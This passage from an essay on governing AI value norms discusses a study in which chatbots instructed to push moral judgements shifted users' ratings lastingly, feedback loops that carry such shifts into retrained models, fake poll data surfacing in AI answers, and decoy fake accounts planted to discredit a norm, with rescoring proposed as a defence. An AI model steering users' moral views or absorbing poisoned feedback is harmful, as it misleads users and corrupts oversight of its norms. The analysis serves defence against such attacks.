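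Talking to a corrupted model may also change people's views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions to push for a stricter judgement, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversations.

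The study is small, and some of the shift it found might have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle on their own. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled this out, but the neutral conversations are a weak comparison because their average rating started near the middle. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, whereas a model with one corrupted norm might have a gentler effect, repeated over many conversations.

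If users' opinions do shift, retraining on honest ratings will carry the shift into the new model. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, opinions had moved by 4 points, and the shift faded by 5% each month. If the developer deletes every false rating and retrains on the rest, the new model will match users' shifted opinions, and about half of the 4-point shift will remain 13 months later.

False numbers can also persist in other systems after their source is gone. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's invented poll results had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. The aggregator Decision Desk HQ removed 17 of the firm's polls from its averages, but that could not correct what voters had already read.

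### Attacks meant to be found

After Wedgewood's confession, the chair of the US Federal Communications Commission called the polls "fake", according to a Talking Points Memo headline linked in Innovating for the Public Good. One firm's dishonesty had given people a reason to doubt all the honest firms. An attacker who opposes a moral change could try to discredit it in the same way, by adding obviously fake accounts to the side that supports it and waiting for someone to notice. These accounts don't need a careful history, because the plan works only if investigators catch them and the campaign's real members then have to prove that they exist.

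Rescoring is the best protection against this. In the example above, the rule passed with or without the 30 fake approvals, so the developer should delete them, publish the new figure and keep the rule. Freezing every norm that had attracted fake support would let anyone willing to run 30 bad accounts veto a norm. Open-ended investigations would have much the same effect, so a review needs a deadline, after which a norm takes effect if it has passed both the rescoring and an outside survey.
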